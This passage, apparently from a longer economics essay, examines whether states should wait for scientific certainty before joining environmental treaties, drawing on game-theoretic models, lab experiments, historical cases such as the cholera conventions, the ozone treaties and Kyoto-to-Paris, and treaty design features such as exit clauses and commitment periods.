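Suppose that the catastrophe happens only if states together do too little. In Barrett's model, each of N states chooses how much to cut its emissions, qᵢ, and Q is the total. State i receives

πᵢ = bQ − cqᵢ²/2

and loses a further X if Q falls short of a threshold. The first term is the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, the second is the cost of the state's own cuts, and X is the catastrophe.

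Barrett gives an example with twenty states, b = c = 1 and a threshold of 600 units of cuts, or 30 per state. Cutting 30 units costs a state 450. If it cuts only 1 unit while the other nineteen do their share, it saves 449.5 but loses 29 because gradual climate change is faster, and it also brings on the catastrophe. So each state does its share, provided the others do, if its loss from the catastrophe, X, is at least 420.5.

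If X is below 50, the catastrophe is not worth avoiding even for all twenty states together. If X is between 50 and 420.5, they would all be better off avoiding it, but each would rather leave the cuts to the others, and no treaty in this example can stop them from doing so. The best treaty they can manage has three members, which cut 3 units each. The seventeen states outside it cut 1 unit each, which brings the total to 26 of the 600 units needed.

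When the catastrophe penalty X is above 420.5, a treaty with all twenty members is stable. If one state left, the other nineteen would reduce their own cuts just enough that the leaver would rather make up the difference than suffer the catastrophe. At X = 500, the leaver would cut about 32.6 units instead of 30. A known threshold with a large enough penalty makes all twenty states pivotal, compared with only eleven in the all-or-nothing model, and no state has to threaten the others because the penalty comes from nature.

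States still need a treaty, because no state can reach the threshold alone. If each expects the others to do nothing, none will do enough. But now they only have to agree on which of two stable outcomes to aim for, and they all prefer the same one. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and treaties are good at solving it.

Barrett then introduced uncertainty. If the states don't know how bad the catastrophe would be, nothing important changes, because risk-neutral states use the expected value of X. If they don't know where the threshold is, coordination normally breaks down, because one state's effort no longer decides whether the catastrophe happens. Each extra unit of effort only makes the catastrophe slightly less likely, and the state that contributes it gets a small part of the benefit. This is the usual free-rider problem, and it makes little difference whether the distribution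 has a thin or a fat tail. Barrett concludes that fear of a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold "strengthens the imperative to cooperate without improving the prospects for collective action".

This changes what states could gain by waiting. The models in the earlier sections concern uncertainty about the size of the harm, and in Barrett's model resolving that uncertainty brings little benefit. But locating the threshold could be very valuable, if scientists can do so precisely enough and in time.

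### How precise does the warning have to be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in forty groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of how much they would each contribute.

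When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight out of ten groups reached the target. When they knew the target but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group escaped the loss. Groups bought only 77 chips on average, and nine out of ten bought too few to have any chance. In a fourth version, with both the target and the loss uncertain, three groups had a small chance of escaping the loss, but none did.

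The students who didn't know the target proposed more than the others, 166 chips on average, but then contributed about half that. Questionnaire answers suggest that they used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. Most of the students were risk averse, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that this affected how they played. This is a small reason not to rely too heavily on ρ to predict behavior, though governments may act differently from students playing for a few euros.

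Theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, and the group is just short of the top of the range. Another expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. It also lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. A selfish player will buy it only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be at most 15.8.

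Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for this dividing line with 500 students, again in groups of ten and with ten groups for each range:

| Target | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
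| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, where the range is only ten chips wider, every group suffered it. Cutting the uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 made no difference to the outcome.

The students in these games knew from the start how much uncertainty they faced, whereas states that wait for better evidence start out very uncertain and hope to become less so. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, designed a game for groups of six in which uncertainty could fall partway through. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups unexpectedly received better information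 after the fifth round.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not improve the groups' chances of avoiding disaster. The precise one raised contributions, and the groups' chances rose from 42% to 61%, but this improvement could easily be due to luck because there were only ten groups of each kind. Groups with the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe for $22 each, but only two of the ten did so. Most seem to have aimed at the middle of the range, which left them with about an even chance of disaster.

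The players couldn't sign a binding treaty, so the experiments test the incentives in Barrett's model more than treaties themselves. Still, the results suggest that states that wait for better science may not benefit until it becomes very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg think creating a penalty that doesn't depend on nature is more promising. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restrict trade with states outside it.

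### When waiting makes the disaster more likely

In the earlier models, states' behavior never affects the odds that the harm is high. But the chance of a disaster may depend on what states do in the meantime, making the risk endogenous.

Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, modelled a treaty over two periods, where pollution in the first period raises the probability of a sudden shift to much higher damage in the second. They found that this link between pollution and risk can increase participation, and that full cooperation is possible only when the link exists. If the shift is large enough, their model no longer produces the small coalitions typical of this literature.

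A rough calculation with the all-or-nothing model shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose γ is 0.0952 and each state's activity also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If the disaster would do 10 units of harm to every state, each unit of activity adds 0.1 to the expected harm to each state. For risk-neutral states, this is the same as raising γ to 0.1952, and the stable coalition shrinks from eleven members to six. If the harm would be 50, the coalition shrinks to two. If it would be more than about 90, the adjusted γ is above 1, and all twenty states stop out of self-interest, so a treaty is unnecessary.

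Nkuiya and colleagues also compared fixed with variable membership. With endogenous risk, variable membership leads to less pollution in the first period and more in the second. Since first-period pollution brings on the shift, this is another point in favor of signing early and deciding again later, as in Ulph's two-period model.

### How small a chance of disaster is enough?

States may also have no way to learn the truth before the disaster happens. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the signals scientists look for before a tipping point can fail to appear, be false alarms, or come so late that few immediate options remain besides adaptation and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Hurlstone and colleagues add that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, and that states may find it only after crossing it.

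Uneventful years are not very informative either. Suppose an activity is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% chance of disaster every year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 45%. The states have run a 9% risk of disaster to get that evidence.

The earlier rule for waiting can include this danger. States should wait one period only if

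δG/(1 − δ) > C + qL

Here G is the gain in each later period from having learned first, C is the cost of a period without a treaty, and δ is the discount factor. The new term is qL, where q is how much the lack of a treaty raises the chance of disaster during the wait, and L is the total discounted loss the disaster would cause over all later periods.

In the twenty-state example at ρ = 5, G is 0.046 and C is 0.930. If the states discount the future at 3% a year and the facts will arrive in one year, the left side is about 1.5, so they should wait if there is no risk of disaster. If a disaster would permanently halve every state's payoff, L is about 352 in the same units, and waiting becomes a mistake once q exceeds 0.17%, or about one in 600.

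The table shows the chance of disaster that reverses the advice for smaller and larger disasters, and for states that are much less risk averse:

| Share of every state's payoff lost for good | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 5% |
| 25% | 27% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.0003% |

The advice reverses so easily at ρ = 5 partly because waiting had so little benefit to begin with. But risk aversion also gives the disaster far more weight, so it becomes a strong reason not to wait when waiting could end in disaster.

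The last row shows, on a small scale, both Weitzman's argument and Arrow's objection to it. At ρ = 5, the tolerable chance falls toward zero as the loss approaches everything a state has. At ρ = 0.5, utility has a floor, and even the loss of everything would reverse the advice only if its chance exceeded 3.6%. The advice such a rule gives about extreme disasters therefore depends heavily on the shape of the utility function in a range where nobody has measured it.

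The value of q includes only the risk that an early treaty would remove. The early treaty at ρ = 5 has eight members and reduces total activity by about 37%. If the chance of disaster is proportional to activity, the total chance during the year would have to be nearly half a percent, rather than 0.17%, for waiting to be a mistake in the third row. If a treaty could not reduce the risk, q would be zero and the disaster would be no reason to hurry.

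### What people do when they don't know how long they have

Most experiments on this question build on one that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, which Barrett describes. Six players with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €120, and could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they failed, each had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. If everyone gave €2 every round, each player was guaranteed to keep €20, while if no one gave anything, each would keep an average of €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett blames the ban on communication between players. Hurlstone and colleagues report a later experiment, by Tavoni and others, in which non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success.

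In games like this, where everyone knows the deadline, it can make sense to put off contributing. Players in the simulations of *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* usually gave their fair share, but as late as the rules allowed. They gave earlier if the common account earned interest, and reached the target less often if it was uncertain.

In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) asked what happens without a known deadline. They simulated a population whose members play in pairs for up to four rounds. Contributions lower the probability of a loss in the current round and all later ones, but cannot recover earlier losses. Over many generations, players copy the strategies that earn the most.

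Waiting worked well only if the possible loss came in the last round, the players knew this, and the risk dropped sharply once contributions passed a threshold. Players could then remove nearly all the risk by contributing just before the loss could occur. If the loss could come in every round, or in one round that nobody could predict, the successful players contributed early. This was also true when some players were richer than others or stood to lose a larger share of their wealth. Smaller losses that could recur had a similar effect to a total loss.

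These results support early action against a danger with no known date, but they are less informative about waiting for evidence. A player who waits in this model learns nothing new about how contributions affect the risk, so waiting lacks the benefit it has under Full Learning. The simulations show that delay is a poor way to save money, but its value as a way to get information depends on how much there is to learn and how soon, as in the rule above.

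Human players also act sooner when the deadline is uncertain, but they don't necessarily do better. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated Milinski's game without mentioning the climate and added two versions with an uncertain end. In one, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onward. In the other, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the sixth onward. All three versions lasted ten rounds on average, and the players knew this.

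With a fixed deadline, more than 65% of groups reached the target. Mild uncertainty about the deadline led players to contribute earlier and left the success rate about the same. With greater uncertainty, they contributed earlier still, but fewer groups succeeded. To be safe, players had to give a lot in the first few rounds, and they hesitated because they didn't know whether the others would. Fewer players gave exactly half of their money, which would have been a fair share, while more gave too little and others made up for them.

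The groups that succeeded despite the uncertainty tended to contain players whose contributions rose and fell with what the others had given earlier. When the deadline was fixed, most players gave their share whatever the others did.

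## Have states waited for certainty before joining real treaties?

Governments have sometimes waited for better evidence before joining treaties and sometimes joined without it. They argued about cholera for four decades before agreeing on rules, but they limited ozone-depleting chemicals before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. In most cases the cost of joining changed along with the evidence, so it is hard to tell whether governments had been waiting for better evidence or a lower cost.

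### Cholera and plague

The best historical case for waiting comes from the International Sanitary Conferences, which Cooper described in the volume by Cooper and colleagues. The first met in Paris in 1851, with eleven countries. According to *Adrien Proust*, an article on a French physician who attended several later conferences, Britain and Austria argued that cholera spread through the general atmosphere and that quarantine was useless against it. The meetings from 1859 to 1874 achieved little.

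Robert Koch identified the cholera bacillus in 1883 and 1884. At the next conference, in Rome in 1885, he argued as a German delegate that drinking water spread the disease. The British delegates rejected any suggestion that ships might bring cholera from India to Europe and blocked discussion of cholera's causes.

States agreed on a convention at Venice in 1892, about eight years after Koch's discovery. The UK Parliament's treaty database entry, *International Sanitary Convention (1892)*, lists fourteen parties, including Britain, and dates the signing to 30 January. Austria, Germany, France, Belgium and Denmark ratified it between 30 July and 9 August that year.

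These dates fit Cooper's view that countries cooperate only once they largely agree about what a measure will achieve. But Britain also had reason to hold out because it opposed any rule that might hinder its trade. *Cholera, Quarantine and the English Preventive System, 1850–1895* attributes the failure of most of the conferences to disputes over trade, quarantine and shipping.

By 1892 the science had made protection cheaper and better understood. *The past and present of pandemic management* describes how delegates at Venice hoped to rely less on quarantine by using bacteriological tests, steam sterilization and medical inspections. An Italian delegate, Count d'Arco, wanted a system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce". Britain may have signed because it accepted the evidence, because the new rules cost its shipping less, or for both reasons.

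The governments were also waiting to learn whether quarantine worked, whereas states in the treaty models are waiting to learn how large the harm will be. Nobody in 1851 doubted that cholera was deadly, but outbreaks had repeatedly got past quarantine, and governments disagreed about its value. A state that joins an agreement on a useless remedy takes on its burdens and gets no protection, so a state unsure whether the remedy works has a better reason to wait than one that is unsure only about the size of the harm.

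States signed a treaty on plague before they knew how the disease spread. Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacillus in Hong Kong in 1894, and plague broke out in Bombay in 1896. States signed the *International Sanitary Convention for preventing the introduction and spread of the Plague* on 19 March 1897, a year before Paul-Louis Simond published his evidence that fleas carry the disease. They agreed to ratify within a year, but a state could leave after five years, and the others would remain bound. These terms made it less risky to sign under such uncertainty.

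### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. For the next ten years the danger seemed first to grow and then to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4 percent. Governments then made three agreements in just over five years:

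| Date | What scientists knew | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985, Vienna Convention | CFCs could destroy ozone in theory, but nobody had confirmed a loss in the atmosphere | To cooperate on research, with no limits on CFCs |
| September 1987, Montreal Protocol | A hole in the ozone layer had appeared over Antarctica, but its cause was in dispute | To halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century |
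| June 1990, London amendments | CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and ozone was thinning elsewhere too | To end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 |

British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole two months after the Vienna meeting. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in the same month that research flights over Antarctica produced the strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible.

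So governments made partial commitments before they were certain and promised more as the evidence became stronger, much like the states in the earlier example that sign at once and decide again after learning more. But membership did not change as the all-or-nothing model predicts, with bad news shrinking the coalition. The news about ozone was bad from 1985 onwards, and the treaty gained members while its demands increased.

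One reason may be that some states had little to gain by free riding. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States health benefits far greater than the costs, even if it acted alone. In the model, this means γ is above 1, so the state restrains itself even without a treaty. The protocol's trade restrictions also gave outsiders a reason to join that was unrelated to ozone.

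The date a state joined also doesn't show, by itself, whether it was waiting for better evidence. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, several years after scientists had settled the cause of the hole. Both had objected to the cost of replacing CFCs, and they joined after the London meeting set up a fund to help developing countries pay it.

### Banning weapons before armies depend on them

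Some arms treaties also came early. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them to develop or stockpile germ weapons, in April 1972. Japan had used such weapons in China during the Second World War and several powers had worked on them since, but no major army relied on them. A 1977 convention on environmental modification forbids states to use techniques such as artificial storms or earthquakes against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. During the Vietnam War, the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season, but nobody had weapons on the scale the convention describes.

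The states that joined did so before they knew how destructive these weapons could become, but most gave up little that they wanted. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without asking for anything in return, and his advisers doubted that such weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal. These treaties are therefore better evidence that states will commit early when they give up little by doing so than that they will commit early whenever a danger is uncertain.

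Joining early did not guarantee restraint either. In the treaty models, members always comply, but the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then expanded a secret programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention has no inspection system that might have exposed the programme sooner.

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By the time they discussed renewing the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had begun to look useful, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. This resembles the three-state example, where a state that would have signed behind the veil prefers to stay out once it knows its own interests.

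### The road from Kyoto to Paris

If risk-averse states do better to wait for the facts, that might explain why governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 but didn't reach a broader climate agreement until Paris in 2015. President Bush's letter of March 2001 does cite doubt about the science, but as support for an objection he already had about cost. In the passage that Kolstad quotes, Bush first warned against actions "that could harm consumers", then added that this was especially true because the science was incomplete.

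In his letter to four senators, Bush also objected that Kyoto exempted most of the world, including China and India. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the protocol, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries.

The United States had also ratified an earlier climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992, when the evidence of danger was weaker than in 2001. That treaty set no binding limits on emissions, whereas Kyoto required much more.

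A more basic problem for this explanation is that Paris was not a case of Full Learning in the models' sense, because states still did not know the size of the harm in 2015. One important measure is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990 and gave the same range in 2013, in its last assessment before Paris.

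The IPCC became more certain about the cause of recent warming, judging it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of it, and "very likely" in 2007. Yet the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a binding successor to Kyoto, which suggests that the added certainty was not enough for cautious governments.

Some of the states most at risk did not wait for certainty. Fiji, Antigua and Barbuda, and Tuvalu all ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, before most industrial countries had. They had much to lose from climate change, and joining required almost nothing of them because the protocol set no emission limits for developing countries.

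At least four other explanations could account for the delay. Each implies that a different kind of change should bring states in:

| Why states held back | What should bring them in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| They did not know the size of the harm | Better estimates | The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity in 2013 as in 1990 |
| Cutting emissions cost too much | Cheaper technology | The price of solar panels fell by well over half between 2009 and 2015 |
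| Rich and poor states disagreed about who should pay | A different division of the burden | Kyoto limited only industrial countries, while Paris asks every member for a target |
| Governments at home opposed the treaty | A change of government | Australia ratified Kyoto in December 2007, days after a new government took office |
| The treaty asked too much | Milder obligations | Kyoto took over seven years to enter into force, while Paris, where states choose their own targets, took less than one |

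Technology, the division of the burden and the form of the treaty had all changed by 2015, so we can't tell from the success at Paris which of them mattered most. To separate their effects, we need cases in which only one thing changed. Australia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol comes close. The protocol's text, the cost of cutting emissions and the scientific evidence were essentially unchanged between November and December 2007, but voters had replaced a government that opposed ratification with one that had promised it.

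Risk aversion probably contributed less to delays than cost or treaty design, but it is difficult to rule out. Nobody has an independent measure of how risk averse each government was, and the model could make almost any delay look sensible by assuming enough risk aversion (a high enough ρ). The risk aversion explanation would gain support if a government refused a treaty, then joined on the same terms and at the same cost after its own estimate of the harm became more precise.

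### What ratification dates can reveal

Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, collected data on 52 environmental treaties for 1975 to 2017, which can reveal patterns that a single case cannot. The data describe each country's situation when negotiators adopted a treaty's text, when the country signed it and when the country ratified it.

Part of this work uses a Cox model, which statisticians developed to study how long patients survive. Applied to treaties, it estimates the hazard of ratification, roughly the chance that a state which has not yet ratified will do so on a given day:

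h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + ...)

Each z is a characteristic of the state, such as its income or whether it has signed, and each b measures how much that characteristic affects the hazard. The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard for a state whose z values are all zero, and it can rise or fall over time. If exp(b) for signature were 1.5, a state that had signed would be 50 percent more likely to ratify on any given day than an otherwise identical state that had not.

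Nazarova uses this model to test whether signing makes ratification more likely, and whether it matters if the signing government also negotiated the treaty. Signature has some legal force, though economists have tended to treat it as a formality. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signs and then waits has accepted a weak obligation, which the two-stage treaty models leave out.

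Another part of the thesis examines whether states influence one another's timing. It uses 1,895 observations, 1,382 on treaties open to every state and 513 on treaties with restricted membership. If ratifications cluster, states may be following their neighbours or trading partners, or they may be responding separately to the same news. The dates alone are not enough to tell which.

The Cox model has a related weakness as a test of waiting. New evidence about a common danger reaches all states at about the same time. In a study of a single treaty, the baseline hazard, h₀(t), absorbs anything that changes every state's chance of ratifying equally, including the effect of that evidence. The model can help explain why one state ratifies before another, but it is much less useful for explaining why all of them ratify late, which is what the theory of waiting is about.

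Earlier studies mostly looked for differences between states. Fredriksson and Gaston (2000) found that countries with more civil liberties ratified the 1992 climate convention sooner. Von Stein (2008) studied ratification of both that convention, which has no binding limits, and the Kyoto Protocol, which has them, so the two can be compared.

Wagner (2016) modeled the Montreal Protocol as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and used the ratification dates to estimate how governments affected one another. In the model, the net benefit of joining rises over time. It could have risen because the science improved or because substitutes for CFCs became cheaper, and the ratification dates don't show which.

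Few studies measure uncertainty itself. Nazarova's country data come from databases of elections, political institutions, regime types and economic conditions, which don't record how much harm a government expected from a problem or how sure it was. A direct test would need the estimates governments were using before and after major scientific reports, both for states that joined and for states that stayed out. Without such data, the statistical work neither confirms nor refutes the claim that states wait for the facts.

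### Joining to bind the next government

A state that joins a treaty years after others may have joined late for reasons other than new information. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, offer another explanation. A government would like its successors to protect the environment, but expects that they will prefer to spend money on their own priorities instead. By joining a treaty, it can commit them to protect the environment more than they otherwise would.

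Harstad and Kessler represent this conflict with a number, β. If β is 1, future governments will do exactly what today's government wants them to do. β falls further below 1 the more often parties alternate in power and the more they disagree about how to spend money.

Suppose β is 0.5 and each country's emissions do a tenth as much harm in every other country as at home. Today's government would like its successors to cut emissions by 1 unit, but without a treaty they will cut only 0.5. In a treaty with seven members, each would have to cut 1.6 units. That is more than the government wants for its own country's sake, but it joins because the treaty binds its successors and because the other members cut more if it is a member.

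If β were 1, no more than three countries would join a treaty of this kind. If β were 0.5, Harstad and Kessler's published formula would allow up to ten, although the payoffs they set out seem to support only seven. Whether the limit is seven or ten, domestic conflict makes a larger treaty possible.

This explanation fits local problems better than global ones. If emissions do as much harm abroad as at home, as with climate change, the limit stays at three no matter how low β is, because the temptation to free ride outweighs the benefit of binding successors. Harstad and Kessler cite treaties on wetlands, sea turtles and migratory animals, which protect habitats within each member's borders. New states keep joining these treaties even though their texts hardly change.

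That would be puzzling in the usual models, where a state joins only if the others will do more in return. In Harstad and Kessler's model, a state can gain even if no other member changes its behavior. They also find that for any small, demanding treaty, there is a broader one with milder obligations that every country would prefer.

A government that has waited for evidence should join a treaty soon after an important scientific finding, whereas one that wants to bind its successors has most reason to join when it expects to lose power. But joining binds successors only if the treaty is hard to leave. President Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016, a few months before he left office, but Donald Trump announced in 2017 that he would withdraw. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025.

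## Can a treaty be written so that states need not wait?

The United States could leave the Paris Agreement and later rejoin it because the agreement has an exit clause. The formal case for waiting is strongest when states cannot leave a treaty and their obligations stay the same whatever the evidence. Negotiators can include an exit clause and let obligations change with the evidence. These provisions usually reduce what states give up by joining early, but they can also weaken the treaty, because members find it harder to rely on one another.

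### Agreements that expire

Negotiators can give an agreement an end date and replace it when it expires. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this choice for two risk-averse states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the agreement produces a gain of 20 in each of two periods. Each of the two states expects 10 on average, but one will get 16 and the other 4. With ρ = 2, a state values that gamble at only 6.4. If they sign for both periods, the uneven division lasts for both. If they sign for one period, they can see which state gained more and then agree on terms that give them 10 each. The state that gained more accepts because the old agreement has ended and its bargaining power is no greater than before. Even if the new talks reduce each state's gain by 1, the remaining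 9 is better than 6.4. But if the division could only be 12 and 8, each state would value the gamble at 9.6, which is more than 9, so a single long agreement would be better.

Renegotiation is worth less when other events, which Koremenos calls noise, also affect the results. If these events cause as much variation in outcomes as the agreement does, states should attribute only about half of any shortfall to the agreement, and new terms will correct only that half.

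In Koremenos's model, states learn how an agreement works only by operating under it, so waiting would teach them nothing. In Ulph and colleagues' model, states learn the facts whether or not anyone signs. Real dangers involve both kinds of learning. Scientists can study a pollutant without a treaty, but governments may have to try controlling it to find out what that costs and whether it works.

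Koremenos tested the model on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Governments didn't know who would join, or how the treaty would affect their security and their civilian nuclear industries. Some feared it would obstruct European integration, a fear that proved groundless. The governments agreed to hold regular reviews and to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

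This fits the model, but it is a single case, and the end date also created a risk. *Networked Nonproliferation* describes a real fear before 1995 that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, would prevent an indefinite extension. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, later said that the members' unanimous resolve to extend the treaty in some form mattered most. A treaty whose members are less united could lapse at its end date.

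End dates are common. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) found them in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones in a random sample. About half of security agreements also have one, with an average term of five years. These figures don't show that, without an end date, states would have waited to join. Negotiators may have other reasons for choosing a term, and *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* emphasizes the role of existing laws and institutions.

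### How long to commit

Even states that are certain about the danger may hesitate to sign a long agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. States that care about the future find an agreement easier to enforce, because they have more to lose if it breaks down. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. A shorter agreement gives them less reason to hold out.

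Nkuiya (2012), in *The Effects of the Length of the Period of Commitment*, simulated a treaty among twenty identical states whose pollution accumulates. At the start of each commitment period, states decide whether to join and then keep their emissions constant until the period ends. The length of the period changes how many join at the start:

| Length of each commitment | Members at the start |
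|---|---|
| Up to 4 units of time | 10 |
| Between 4 and about 61 | Falls from 10 to 7 |
| More than about 61, or permanent | 7 |

The units are years if the discount rate of 2.5 percent is annual. Nkuiya's explanation is that a longer commitment reduces what states could gain from full cooperation, and therefore their incentive to ratify. This is probably because members cannot adjust their emissions as the stock of pollution changes. In this model, states learn nothing new about the harm, so short commitments have an advantage even without uncertainty.

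The advantage doesn't last. With a commitment of one unit, members drop out as pollution builds up, while a commitment of 183 units keeps its seven members until it ends. The long agreement therefore has more members between about 130 and 170 units of time. The shortest commitment Nkuiya tried always led to the lowest emissions, but members gained most from a longer one. Nkuiya does not claim that these results hold generally, and they depend on particular numbers and functional forms.

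Short agreements also mean more frequent talks. Beccherle and Tirole found that states may put off investing in clean equipment if the investment would weaken their position in the next round.

### The right to leave

Exit rules vary widely. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but no state can leave the Paris Agreement in its first three years, and after that it must give a year's notice (Huikuri 2023). The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

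An exit clause limits what a state can lose by joining too soon. Suppose eleven of the twenty states in the earlier example sign a treaty and then learn that γ is low, at 0.0615. Each member loses about 0.32 per period by restraining itself, compared with having no treaty. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a member would lose about 11 units in total under a permanent treaty, but only about 1.2 if it could leave after four years, as under the Paris terms.

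But the same clause also lets states leave if γ turns out to be high, when each would rather let the others carry on without it.

A notice period makes sudden departures less attractive. Suppose the states know that γ is 0.0952. A member that leaves without warning gains about 0.90 in each period until the other ten stop cooperating. After that, it is 0.047 per period worse off than before it left. If the others take one period to react and the treaty never recovers, any state with a discount factor below about 0.95 benefits from leaving. If the state has to give notice, the others can prepare to stop on the day it leaves, and it gains nothing.

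Notice periods might therefore attract members by protecting each from sudden withdrawal by the others. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tested this on 619 environmental treaties. It cites *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), a study of 86 agreements that found longer notice periods where states had stronger incentives to break their promises.

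Compared with a treaty requiring exactly 12 months' notice, one requiring more had over ten times the odds of attracting another signature from 2004 to 2014, and one requiring less had about a sixth of the odds. But only about 2 percent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, required more than 12 months, and from 1994 to 2004 such treaties attracted fewer signatures. Habit also seems to matter. A state that had signed four treaties with a given type of notice period, instead of one, had about twice the odds of signing another.

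Peacock and colleagues also scored treaties from 0 to 3 for how much flexibility they gave to states that stayed in, for example through reservations, exceptions and amendments. Each additional point roughly doubled the odds of a signature. The odds were much lower for treaties that allowed sanctions against members that broke the rules. States seem to prefer treaties that they can adjust and that others cannot easily enforce against them, so the terms that attract more signatures may also make a treaty weaker.

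### Promising little at first

Governments can also begin with a framework convention, which sets general aims and procedures, and add binding limits later in separate protocols. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the 1992 climate convention both took this form. Joining such a convention commits a government to little, so even a very uncertain government has little reason to stay out.

But a framework only postpones the decision about when to accept limits. States make that decision when they consider a protocol, which they can still refuse, as the United States did with Kyoto after ratifying the climate convention. Until a protocol takes effect, the harm may continue much as it would without a treaty. Governments do gain a place to negotiate and a procedure that is ready when the evidence improves.

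Weak terms can also help bring in a reluctant power. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, treats easy exit as a concession that other governments can make to a state whose power is growing. He argues that this helps explain why weak agreements often become more constraining.

The Montreal Protocol included a stronger way to adapt. Its members must reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A government that joined in 1987 therefore accepted that others might later tighten some of its obligations against its will, though it could still leave after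 giving notice.

### Conditions written into the treaty

Negotiators can also decide in advance how obligations will change with new evidence. Since 2011, the states that fish for southern bluefin tuna have used a formula to calculate a recommended catch from data about the stock. They agreed on the formula before they knew whether the next figures would be good or bad, so they have less to argue about when the figures arrive.

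In the twenty-state example, a trigger of this kind makes joining more attractive. If eleven risk-neutral states have to restrain themselves only when γ proves high, each expects to gain 0.209 per period compared with having no treaty, instead of 0.047.

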